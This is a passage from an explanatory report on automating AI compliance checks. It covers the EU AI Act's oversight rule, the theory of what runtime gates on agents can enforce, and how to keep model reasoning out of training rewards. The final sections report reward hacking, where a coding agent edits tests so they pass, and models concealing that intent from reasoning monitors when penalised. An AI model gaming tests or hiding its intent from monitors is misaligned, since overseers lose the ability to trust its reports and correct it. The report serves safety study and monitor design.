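Effectiveness is harder to check because it concerns what the overseer could do if something went wrong. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) calls Article 14 a "capability standard". It requires that a person be able to override the system, not that a person be present, and a regulator can't easily verify that ability from outside. If the logs show that an overseer approved 10,000 outputs in a row, the regulator can't tell from them whether she checked each one and found nothing wrong or stopped reading.

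An organisation can get better evidence by planting wrong outputs in the overseer's queue. If she catches 45 of 50, a program can calculate a catch rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 96%. The program cannot determine whether that rate makes her oversight effective, because that depends on how much harm the missed errors would do. She may also be more alert than usual if she knows about the test.

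*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches Article 14 to methods of verification, including confirming that an operator can take control at any time and assessing whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary. A machine can do much of the first check by triggering the override in a test, but the second requires a judgement about people.

A machine is therefore much better at detecting violations of the oversight rule than at confirming compliance. If there is no way to stop the system, oversight is not effective and the checker can return "violated". If every control works, the correct verdict on the whole rule is still "undetermined". The trial in *Governance-as-Code* fits this pattern: its checks on a chatbot found that there was no human oversight, along with two other serious problems that a manual audit had also found. The audit took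 72 hours and the automated process took 18, including 14 hours of human review of the flagged failures.

*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examines twelve tools that help companies work out their duties under the Act. Only five of them cover human oversight. The study concludes that a short questionnaire cannot reliably check compliance with Articles 9 to 15, because the answers depend on datasets, logs, security controls and the organisation's own processes.

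Even the checkable parts become less certain with agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14 assumes an overseer can understand what the system is doing in real time, and that halting the system and reversing its actions are technically possible. But an agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks, and some actions, such as sending an email, are irreversible.

None of these duties applies yet. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, they apply from December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Until late 2027, according to *Doctrine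 as a Fixed Point*, contracts are the only way to settle whether human oversight is real.

### Why lawmakers write vague rules

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that better drafting can reduce the uncertainty in a rule but not eliminate it, because nobody can foresee every combination of facts. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers an ordinary car. Whether it covers a child's electric toy car is unclear, because the people who wrote it were thinking of traffic and never weighed children's play against a quiet park. General words have both clear and doubtful cases, a feature Hart called "open texture".

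When a rule doesn't settle a case, somebody has to decide it. A judge can do that when the case arises, knowing the details, but a programmer has to do it in advance. A program that enforces a ban on vehicles will return some verdict for a toy car whether or not anybody thought about toy cars. An "undetermined" verdict helps only if the programmer foresaw the doubt.

The lawyer and economist Louis Kaplow compared the costs of rules and standards in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). In his terms, a speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, because drivers know its content before they act. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what counts as excessive. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more to use, since every driver has to work out what they require and every court has to decide again. A rule is therefore worth writing for situations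 that recur often and in much the same form, while a standard is better for conduct that is rare or varied.

On this view, the vagueness of Article 14 is deliberate and useful. The article requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" because it covers systems as different as software that ranks job applicants and software that keeps a machine from injuring someone. Any fixed number would be too strict for some systems and too lax for others. Companies can also use a precise threshold to see how little they need to do. If the law required overseers to reverse at least 1% of outputs, a company could comply by reversing 1% at random.

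### Writing rules for machines from the start

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that manual compliance will become unsustainable, and computation the only feasible way to comply, because regulations are growing broader and more expensive to follow while AI systems become larger, more complex and quicker to change. A lawmaker who accepts this has a reason to write rules that a program can apply, rather than leaving each company to translate the rules into code itself.

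In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI agents to take over many compliance tasks, such as running safety evaluations, monitoring for incidents and filing reports. But an agent can't guard a data centre, replace the people in a test that requires human testers, or shorten a compulsory six-month wait. Where automation does work, the cost of regulation should fall as AI improves.

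They therefore propose "automatability triggers", under which a law takes effect only once a machine can do most of the compliance work. Their example is a bill that penalises the unauthorised export of AI models that would greatly help a novice to engineer a pathogen. The bill would come into force a month after the US commerce secretary determined that an automated system could identify the models the bill covers. The system could wrongly include at most 1% of models outside the law, miss at most 1% of those within it, and cost at most $10,000 per model. It would also have to be available to every regulated firm and summarise its analysis for human review. All the figures are placeholders.

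O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how much to regulate AI, acknowledge that a trigger could bring a law into force too late if the danger arrives before the tool. A 1% limit would also be demanding to verify. If a tool made no mistakes on n test cases, the secretary could be 95% confident that its true error rate was below 1% only if

(1 − 0.01)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which requires n ≥ 299.

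The secretary would need about 300 models known to fall under the law to test for misses, and about 300 more known to fall outside it to test for false alarms. There may never be 300 models that make it much easier to engineer a pathogen.

They also suggest that a firm that properly uses an approved compliance tool could be presumed to have obeyed the law unless a regulator rebuts this with evidence. They recommend favouring policy proposals that are easier to automate. That advice has a drawback if the easiest rules to automate are not the ones that prevent the most harm.

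### The oversight rule under both approaches

Under an automatability trigger, a requirement that systems be "effectively" overseen would probably never take effect. Measuring a tool's error rate would require several hundred systems whose oversight was already known to be effective or ineffective, and experts would disagree about many of them. Using a language model as the judge does not solve this problem, because its verdicts would need to be checked against the same kind of systems.

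Lawmakers could instead replace "effectively" in Article 14 with a measurable requirement, such as that a trained overseer be able to halt the system within five seconds and catch at least 90% of planted errors in a monthly test. A provider could then check before release whether it complied, which the current wording does not allow. But Hart's problem returns when a system appears that the drafters did not foresee. An agent that completes a payment in a fraction of a second could meet the five-second limit even though nobody could stop the payment in time. An automated check would pass this system, whereas a court applying the present wording could find that nobody was effectively overseeing the payments.

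Kaplow's test supports treating parts of the rule differently. Companies will test stop controls and log settings often and in much the same way, so defining those requirements precisely is worth the effort. The test favours a standard for judging whether a particular hospital's staff can really supervise a particular diagnostic system, because that question comes up rarely and differs each time.

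The AI Act already has a way to combine vague legal wording with measurable detail. The statute keeps the vague wording, and European standards bodies put the detail into technical standards, which are easier to revise. The law presumes that a system which conforms to these standards meets the corresponding requirements. However, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

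Until a standard on oversight is published, each organisation has to choose its own thresholds. *Governance-as-Code* bases its thresholds, including the confidence level for oversight, on expert judgement about what phrases such as "appropriate levels" mean. Official values can replace them later without a redesign of the rules. For now, two companies could run the same checks on the same system with different thresholds and reach opposite verdicts.

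## What a check on an agent's actions can guarantee

A gate may be unable to enforce a rule even if a machine can check it. For example, a company can check last year's records to see whether its suppliers confirmed every payment an agent made. But when the agent proposes a payment, no gate can guarantee that the supplier will confirm it. Since 2000, computer scientists have worked out which rules a gate can enforce, and several papers from 2026 apply their results to AI agents.

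### Traces, bad prefixes and safety properties

A prefix is the part of an agent's trace up to some point. Suppose an agent may not send any message after reading a confidential file, and its trace is "search, read file, summarise, send". The fourth action breaks the rule, so these four actions form a bad prefix, which means that no later actions can make the trace compliant.

A rule is a safety property if every trace that breaks it has a bad prefix. If P is the set of compliant traces, this means:

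for every trace x outside P, there is some n such that x₁x₂…xₙy is outside P for every continuation y.

"Safety" is a technical term here, unrelated to how dangerous a violation is. The transfer rule is a safety property because the payment that takes a recipient's total over the cap completes a bad prefix. The rule that every payment must eventually receive a confirmation is not a safety property. No prefix is bad, because the confirmation could still arrive however long the supplier has been silent.

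### Monitors that can only halt a program

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives the basic result for monitors that observe a program's steps as it runs and terminate the program if the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating system access controls work this way. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only rules that are safety properties.

The proof starts from three limits on the monitor. It observes only one run, so whether that run complies can't depend on other runs. It has no information about future steps, so it can't allow a violation on the assumption that a later step will repair it, since the program might stop first. It can only reject a run after a finite number of steps, so every violation must be detectable by some definite point. Together, these conditions describe a safety property.

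Schneider's design for such a monitor is a "security automaton", which keeps a current state and updates it at each step. For the rule about confidential files, it needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". Reading a file moves it from the first state to the second, which has no transition for sending a message, so the automaton halts the program if it tries to send one. A two-state automaton would also stop the leak in Kaptein and colleagues' example, an outside email sent after a database read, but it would stop harmless emails too.

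This guarantee holds only if the automaton receives every relevant step. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the definition of "send" must cover them all. An agent that can run shell commands, for instance, might send data in a web request. The program must also be unable to change the automaton's state.

An agent that does nothing complies with every safety property that permits inaction. A monitor that can only halt the agent can therefore prevent forbidden actions but can't make the agent carry out a duty.

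### Actions a monitor can observe but not stop

A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may have to wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Every violation occurs at a definite moment, but the monitor cannot prevent it by halting the program, because time keeps passing. If the rule counted the program's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor could enforce it by halting the program before it exceeded the limit.

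Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), turned this into a general distinction between actions that a monitor can control and actions that it can only observe. They compare two rules about time:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. A monitor can enforce this by refusing logins until it has observed enough clock ticks. It does not need to control the failure or the clock.
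- After a request, the system must deliver within three time units. A monitor can't enforce this, because the violation happens at a clock tick.

Their theorem gives the exact conditions under which a rule can be enforced. A system that has not yet acted must comply with the rule, an algorithm must be able to recognise the beginnings of compliant traces, and every violation must have a bad prefix that ends in an action the monitor can control.

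A company rule requiring an agent to report any incident within 24 hours fails the last condition. A gate can block the agent's other work until it files the report, but the deadline can still pass. Another program could file the report instead, but it would be carrying out the duty itself, and it could also fail.

### Holding actions back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) gives two requirements for enforcement, soundness and transparency. Soundness means that the monitor lets no violation through (no misses), and transparency means that it leaves compliant runs unchanged (no false blocks). Either requirement is easy to meet alone, since a monitor that blocks everything is sound and one that blocks nothing is transparent.

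Ligatti and colleagues showed that a monitor can be both sound and transparent for some rules that are not safety properties, if it can do more than halt the program. Their "edit automaton" can suppress an action and insert it again later. Under the confirmation rule, it would hold back each payment while letting the program continue as if the payment had gone through. When the confirmation appeared, the automaton would release both. Without a confirmation, the payment would never be sent, so no violation would be visible outside the program. Databases use a similar technique when they make a group of changes permanent only once the whole group can succeed.

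The rules that an edit automaton can enforce in this way are called renewal properties. An endless trace complies with a renewal property exactly when there are infinitely many points at which the trace so far complies. At each of those points, the automaton can release the actions it has held back.

Under some rules, such a point may never come. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. If the program always opens the next resource before closing the last, it may eventually close every one, but they are never all closed at once, so the automaton would hold back the program's actions forever.

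The technique also requires the monitor to simulate actions before allowing them. As Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge, a monitor can't simulate sending an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. Similarly, a supplier can't confirm a payment that the monitor is still holding back. Agents' most consequential actions often can't be simulated because they affect people and systems outside the monitor's control.

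### What a gate can enforce when actions are irreversible

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) analyses gates that allow, block or replace the actions an agent proposes, assuming that nobody can undo an action once the gate has allowed it. The main theorem also assumes that the gate gets reliable answers to a fixed set of factual questions, such as whether a recipient is on the approved list. Ray treats fallible judges separately.

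The gate's memory is a register automaton. This has a finite set of states, a few stored values such as the name of the authenticated user, and counters, including a separate one for each recipient if the rule needs it. The theorem covers any rule that permits at least one trace:

Given the reliable answers, a gate can enforce the rule without misses or false blocks if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's kind of automaton can recognise the permitted histories.

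Ray proves that these conditions are sufficient by constructing the gate. It runs an automaton that recognises the permitted histories. The gate allows a proposed action if the history would still be permitted with that action added, and blocks it otherwise. The history therefore never becomes a bad prefix, which is enough for compliance because the rule is a safety property. The gate also never blocks any part of a compliant trace, since every prefix of such a trace is permitted.

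To prove that the rule must be a safety property, suppose a gate makes no errors on a rule that is not one. Then some infinite trace x breaks the rule but has no bad prefix. If the agent proposes the actions of x one at a time, the history plus the proposed action is always also the beginning of some compliant trace. The gate's decision depends only on this shared beginning, so blocking the action would be a false block on the compliant trace. The gate must therefore allow every action in x and miss the violation, which contradicts the assumption.

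An error-free gate must also be able to recognise which finite histories are permitted, because it blocks an action in a history exactly when that history contains a bad prefix.

Ray shows that the theorem still holds for gates that make some decisions at random and for gates that substitute permitted actions for forbidden ones. Neither kind can enforce a rule that isn't a safety property.

The personal-data rule is a safety property because an email that discloses the data breaks the rule no matter what the agent does next. But the theorem applies only if the gate has a reliable way to determine whether a message contains personal data.

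### The transfer rule, payment by payment

For the transfer rule, the automaton needs one counter for each combination of recipient and day. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate adds the amount to the relevant counter and compares the result with the cap. It saves the new total only if it allows the payment. With a cap of €1,000, a sequence of payments might go as follows:

| Step | Day | Recipient | Proposed payment | Counter before | Total if allowed | Decision | Counter after |
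|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday | A | €400 | 0 | 400 | Allow | 400 |
| 2 | Monday | B | €900 | 0 | 900 | Allow | 900 |
| 3 | Monday | A | €300 | 400 | 700 | Allow | 700 |
| 4 | Monday | A | €400 | 700 | 1,100 | Block | 700 |
| 5 | Monday | A | €300 | 700 | 1,000 | Allow | 1,000 |
| 6 | Monday | A | €1 | 1,000 | 1,001 | Block | 1,000 |
| 7 | Tuesday | A | €400 | 0 | 400 | Allow | 400 |

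The gate blocked the payment at step 4, which would have completed a bad prefix. No money moved and A's counter stayed at 700, which left room for the €300 payment at step 5. The payment to B did not change A's counter. The gate started a new counter for A on Tuesday, so it never has to reduce an old one.

The gate enforces the rule exactly, but only on the facts it receives. Ray's version needs a trusted clock to attach the day to each payment. If the gate treats two accounts of the same supplier as two recipients, that supplier can receive €2,000 in a day. The gate must also finish updating a counter before it tests the next payment to the same recipient. Otherwise, after step 3, two payments of €300 proposed at the same moment could both be tested against a total of €700, pass, and bring the total to €1,300.

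### Why no gate can enforce the confirmation rule

Under the confirmation rule, two traces can both start with the agent paying a supplier, who confirms in one trace but never does in the other. The history is empty in both when the agent proposes the payment, so the gate has to make the same decision. If it blocks the payment, it wrongly interferes with the compliant trace. If it allows the payment, it fails to prevent the violation in the other trace, because the money is gone and nothing the gate does later can produce a confirmation.

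Adding a deadline does not solve the problem, because the gate can't stop time from passing. "The supplier must confirm within five days" is a safety property, but it is violated when the fifth day ends without a confirmation.

The company can instead enforce a rule that the agent may not pay a supplier again until the supplier has confirmed the previous payment. This is a safety property, and the gate can enforce it because every violation ends in a payment, which the gate controls. The rule limits the loss to one unconfirmed payment per supplier. Schneider describes a similar rule for online sales, under which a seller who has taken a customer's money may do nothing except provide the service. That rule still allows the seller to stop altogether and leave the customer with nothing.

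### Analysing the rules themselves

Organisations also want to analyse a set of rules before using it, for example to find rules that can never block anything. This can be much harder than enforcing the rules. Ray proves that no algorithm can find such rules in every policy if policies may use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero.

The proof uses a Minsky machine, a very simple computer with two counters. Its program can only add one to a counter, subtract one, or choose the next instruction according to whether a counter is zero, but such machines can carry out any computation. Ray turns the machine's program into a policy. Each time the agent takes an action called "tick", the policy performs the machine's next instruction, and it forbids the tick that would bring the machine to its halt instruction. The policy therefore forbids something only if the machine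 eventually halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will halt, so no algorithm can determine for every policy whether it forbids anything.

A gate can still enforce this policy easily. It performs one instruction per tick and blocks the tick that would reach the halt instruction, so it doesn't have to compute in advance whether that tick will come.

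Simple caps and revocations avoid the difficulty. Ray describes a class of policies in which counters only go up and each test compares a fixed number with one counter or with that counter plus a proposed amount. An action that names a recipient can read or change only that recipient's counters. This class includes the transfer rule and the rule that an agent may send nothing after the user revokes its access.

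Two simplifications make these policies tractable. First, if the cap is €1,000 and amounts are in whole euros, the analysis can treat all totals above €1,000 as the same, so it needs only the values from 0 to 1,001. Second, recipients do not affect one another, so if any recipient's total can exceed the cap, it can also do so when there are no other recipients. The analysis can therefore check one recipient instead of an unlimited number. The memory it needs grows at most polynomially with the length of the policy, although the time may still grow exponentially.

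A small change can take a policy outside this class. For example, a rule that an agent may never pay out more than it has received compares two counters. Both only go up, but the difference between them can fall, so it can act as a counter that goes down. Ray notes that allowing such comparisons can bring the undecidability back.

Basin and colleagues showed that a program can determine in advance whether a monitor could enforce a given rule, provided the rule is written as an automaton with finitely many states. No program can do this for every rule if the automaton also has an unlimited stack, a memory in which it can read only the latest entry.

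### Checking code before it runs

An agent may write a script that makes all its payments and ask to run it, instead of proposing them one at a time. If the gate has to decide from the code alone, it must predict everything the script might do. Under Rice's theorem, published in 1953, no algorithm can determine correctly for every program whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written and some programs have it while others lack it. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives "This agent stays within its refund limit" as an example of such a property. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) points out that the theorem applies to every policy on programs' effects that lies between allowing everything and forbidding everything.

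To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a script would exceed the payment cap. Someone could then write a script that runs the checker on the script's own code. If the checker returns "satisfied", the script exceeds the cap, and if it returns "violated", the script stops without paying anyone. Either verdict would be wrong, so no such checker exists.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a less contrived example. A program searches the even numbers above two for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. To certify it, a checker would have to prove the conjecture, which is still an open problem.

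If a program will eventually break a prohibition, running it for long enough in an isolated copy of its environment will reveal the violation, but a thousand steps without a violation do not show that the next step is harmless. With a time limit, a checker can determine whether the program breaks the prohibition within that limit by running it until the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always correct must run for almost the whole limit on some programs. Simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that such programs are rare unless someone builds them deliberately, so the theorem matters most when the author of the code may be trying to get past the check.

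A checker can still catch every violation if it is allowed to block some compliant programs. In this approach, called conservative analysis, the checker approves only programs it can prove compliant. For the transfer rule, it might approve a script only if the script has no loops, pays fixed amounts, calls no other code that could make payments, and could not exceed the cap even if every payment in it went through. It would then reject a harmless script that reads the amount from an invoice. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for language models that can produce any text, a checker that misses no violations must reject infinitely many permitted outputs if no algorithm can decide the policy exactly. They add that the result does not show how often such errors happen in practice.

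*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) applies conservative analysis to skills, which are packages that give an agent new abilities. Its analyser, SkillFortify, deliberately overestimates which resources a skill could access, then compares the estimate with the permissions the skill declares. If even the overestimate stays within those permissions, the skill will too. The Astrée analyser uses the same technique to rule out certain errors in the flight software of the Airbus A380. SkillFortify's guarantee covers only the kinds of behaviour its designers modelled, and a skill that assembles a web address or shell command while it runs may escape the analysis.

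Another approach, which Schneider discusses, is "proof-carrying code", in which whoever writes a program must supply a formal proof that it follows the rule. The gate only has to check the proof mechanically, and it can refuse any program without a valid one.

Pérez-Acle also suggests giving the gate an easier task than classifying every program correctly. It can use a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. For example, a company might promise to admit any script that its staff generate from an approved template. The gate then has to recognise the template and can reject everything else.

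Checking the script's actions as they happen is simpler, where possible. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can be exact whenever an algorithm can recognise a forbidden sequence of actions, even if no algorithm could predict from the code whether that sequence will occur. A gate in front of the payment system can test each payment in the script the same way it tests payments made separately. But the gate may stop the script halfway and leave the work unfinished.

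### When permitted actions add up to a forbidden whole

Schneider shows that several monitors running together, each enforcing its own safety property, enforce all of the properties. Approving actions one at a time does not ensure that they are safe together, since several payments below the cap can add up to more than the cap. For the transfer rule, a monitor can prevent this by keeping a running total. However, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), current runtime monitors for agents give guarantees only one or a few steps ahead, and no system reliably connects the safety of single actions to the safety of a whole task.

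A check that remembers the whole trace still cannot detect violations of some rules. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that arranges a meeting. The assistant may reveal when its user is free or busy, but what it reveals must not depend on why the user is busy. Suppose it offers slot 10 when the busy period is an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 when it is a confidential job interview. The user is free in both slots, so either offer looks permissible on its own. Only a comparison of the two runs shows that the hidden reason changed the offer.

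A rule of this kind is a hyperproperty, which is a rule about sets of traces. A safety property has a single bad prefix as proof of a violation. For the calendar rule, the proof consists of two finite traces, and computer scientists therefore call it a 2-safety property. Pandey and colleagues write the rule as a condition on every pair of traces t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

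Here low(t) is the task and other ordinary inputs, and hi(t) is the sensitive information the assistant may read. D reduces that information to what the assistant is permitted to use for the purpose, in this case whether each slot is free. The assistant's output is obs(t), and α keeps the parts that matter to the policy, such as which slots the assistant offers. The condition requires two runs with the same task and the same free slots to produce the same offer.

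From this, Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which judges one trace at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of the rule. A single trace contains no second offer that could differ from the first, so every trace complies when taken alone. A monitor without false alarms therefore can't flag any trace, however capable it is. The only exception is the trivial case where the permitted information already determines the output, so the hidden information can't change it and there is nothing to detect.

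Agents usually behave somewhat randomly, which makes leaks harder to detect. Two runs may offer different slots by chance, so the rule has to be that, given the permitted information, the hidden reason does not change the probability of any offer. Any single run could have come from either a harmless agent or a leaking one. Comparing many runs gives statistical evidence, but no finite number of runs can determine, for every possible agent, whether it leaks. Suppose an agent's offers are otherwise constant and the hidden reason changes them in one comparison out of 1,000. An auditor who makes 100 comparisons will then miss the leak about 90% of the time, since 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905.

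According to Pandey and colleagues, an organisation that wants to detect such violations has three options. It can accept false alarms, for instance by blocking every message once the assistant has read the reason for an appointment. It can test the agent offline on many pairs of cases. Or it can use a monitor that compares runs in live operation, though none of the six agent guardrails they survey does this.

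Testing the agent can partly solve the health insurer's problem. The insurer's access log shows that an agent opened a genetic test result, but not whether the agent used it to set a price. An auditor can give the agent the same application several times, change only the genetic result, and see whether the price changes. If the price changes consistently, the agent is using the result. If it doesn't, the agent may still use the result in cases the auditor didn't try.

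Prevention is more reliable than detection here. If the assistant receives only a list of free and busy slots, its offers can't depend on why a slot is busy. The insurer can likewise forbid the pricing agent from opening genetic test results and have a separate agent pay the bills for the tests. That rule is an ordinary safety property, and a gate can enforce it by refusing access. The rule protects the applicant only if the results can't reach the pricing agent by another route, such as a shared file or a message from the billing agent.

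## Checks during training, code merging and release

Like the calendar rule, the reasoning rule limits what information one part of a system may receive from another. A model's written reasoning must not influence its reward in training. Developers can ensure this by withholding the reasoning from every program that computes the reward, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all accidentally exposed it to such programs.

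### Why developers leave the reasoning ungraded

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that earned a high reward. Sometimes a model finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A coding agent asked to fix a bug might instead change the tests so that they pass, and it often writes in its reasoning that it is about to do so.

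OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a language model that reads another model's reasoning and detects misbehaviour, including subverted tests and deceived users. When OpenAI penalised models for reasoning that revealed a bad intention, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. A model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the hack or by no longer writing about it, and in the second case it keeps the reward from hacking.

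Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) measures the same effect in a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for hacking accidentally reached the reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that usually accompany hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

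If those features fairly measure how often the model hacked, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the silence. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

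### What a check has to trace

In reinforcement learning, the model receives a task, writes its reasoning, acts and gives an answer. The training software then passes some of this material to one or more graders. A grader can be an ordinary program, such as a test suite, or a language model that reads a transcript and returns a score. The software combines the scores into a reward. A grader breaks the reasoning rule only if it can read the reasoning and its score counts towards the reward, so a checker has to check both conditions.

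| Grader | Can it read the reasoning? | Does its score count towards the reward? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tests run on the model's code | No | Yes | Satisfied |
| Monitor that alerts staff to hacking | Yes | No | Satisfied |
| Language model that scores the full transcript | Yes | Yes | Violated |
| Language model that scores a summary of the transcript | Indirectly | Yes | Violated |
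| Language model whose input nobody logged | Unknown | Yes | Undetermined |

Developers leave the reasoning ungraded so that it is useful for monitoring. A checker that stopped every program from reading it, including the monitor, would defeat the purpose of the rule. A grader that scores a summary of the reasoning is easy to overlook, because its input may not contain any of the original sentences.

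The underlying aim can be written as an equation. If x is the task, c the reasoning, and a the model's actions and answer, the reward R should satisfy

R(x, c, a) = R(x, c′, a) for any two pieces of reasoning c and c′.

Like the calendar rule, this condition compares two cases, so a single score cannot establish a violation. A grader that receives the reasoning may ignore it. Checking whether the grader receives the reasoning is simpler, and a developer who withholds the reasoning does not have to measure its influence.

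### The accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three incidents. Anthropic seems not to have decided whether to avoid grading Claude Opus 4's reasoning, so there was no clear rule to check. With Opus 4.6, a technical error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a separate error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. This second error had already affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing.

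Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after noticing the smaller error. Redwood speculates that many groups were building training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It does not treat the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because the company's safety case for these models did not rely much on written reasoning.

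The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI later disclosed that its new detector had found accidental grading of reasoning in past training runs, including those behind GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories, the records of single attempts at a task. OpenAI had a policy against such grading and a good reputation for following it, but neither the company nor outsiders knew about these lapses until the detector found them.

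OpenAI concluded that the accident had probably done little harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. A measure of how much a monitor can learn from the reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that measure, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research reviewed a draft of the disclosure and mostly agreed. It judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing these models. Its main objection is that both measurements could miss a rare but important change. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowered the score each time. Those cases would make up 1.5% × 0.1% of all trajectories, or 15 in a million. (The review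 gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while still having it, and its reasoning on other subjects would look the same as before.

Whether so few cases could have this effect depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI pointed to experiments in which grading the reasoning did not noticeably change it. All but one involved more affected samples than any released model. Redwood Research replied that those experiments measured properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and that rare mentions of bad goals might disappear faster. It estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the accident had suppressed this kind of evidence.

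OpenAI edited its disclosure in response to the review and answered the most important questions. Its staff also told Redwood Research that the scenario with the dangerous goal was unlikely, but could not share their reasons.

### Scanning afterwards and blocking beforehand

OpenAI's scan found the accidental grading after the company had trained and released the models, so the company could only investigate the damage or repeat the training at great expense. If a check had found the fault before the training run, the company would only have needed to correct the grader's input.

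Redwood Research suggests two tests for finding such faults. The simpler one is to read a random sample of the exact inputs that the graders receive. If a share p of the inputs contains reasoning, a sample of n inputs will include at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Sampling 100 inputs gives a 99.98% chance of catching an error that affects 8% of episodes, and a 78% chance if it affects 1.5%. If the error affects only 0.01% of samples, the chance falls to about 1%, and raising it to 95% would take roughly 30,000 inputs. Redwood Research therefore suggests paying particular attention to influential parts of training, such as the end. Sampling is also harder before the first run, when the developer may not yet have a representative set of training environments.

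The other test takes finished trajectories, changes only the reasoning and computes the reward again. A change in the reward shows that the reasoning influenced it. This works even if the reasoning reached the grader through a summary, provided the test regenerates the summary too. However, language-model graders are somewhat random, which makes small effects hard to detect. Redwood Research imagines a grader that shifts its score by one point out of ten in 1% of cases because of the reasoning. If the shifts all go the same way, the average changes by 0.01 points. If repeated scores for the same transcript have a standard deviation of one point, a test would need about 157,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the 5% significance level. A developer can run that many comparisons automatically, but it is cheaper to remove the reasoning before the grader receives anything.

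To turn this into a gate, the training software could refuse to start a run unless every grader that feeds the reward has passed a test. For example, the software could plant a random string in the reasoning of a practice transcript and search each grader's input for it. If the string appeared, or if the software couldn't inspect the input, the run would not start. This test would catch reasoning copied directly into the input, but it might miss a summary that omits the string. Redwood Research estimates that somebody could have noticed Anthropic's larger error in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

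Even with a perfect check on graders, training could distort the reasoning in other ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, trained models in a coding environment with known weaknesses, which the models learned to exploit despite being told not to. One run included a KL penalty, a common training term that discourages a model from drifting far from its earlier behaviour. The model trained with the penalty learned to hack with reasoning that did not match its actions, while the model trained without it described its hacking faithfully. This compares only two runs, but both would have passed a check only for graders with access to the reasoning.

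Redwood Research mentions two more routes. Developers sometimes train a new model on an older one's outputs, and this may pass on the older model's habits of concealment. Rewarding a model for how its final answers look can also change how it reasons. Redwood Research thinks either effect could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI, and warns against focusing too much on the reasoning rule.

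### From a local hook to a protected branch

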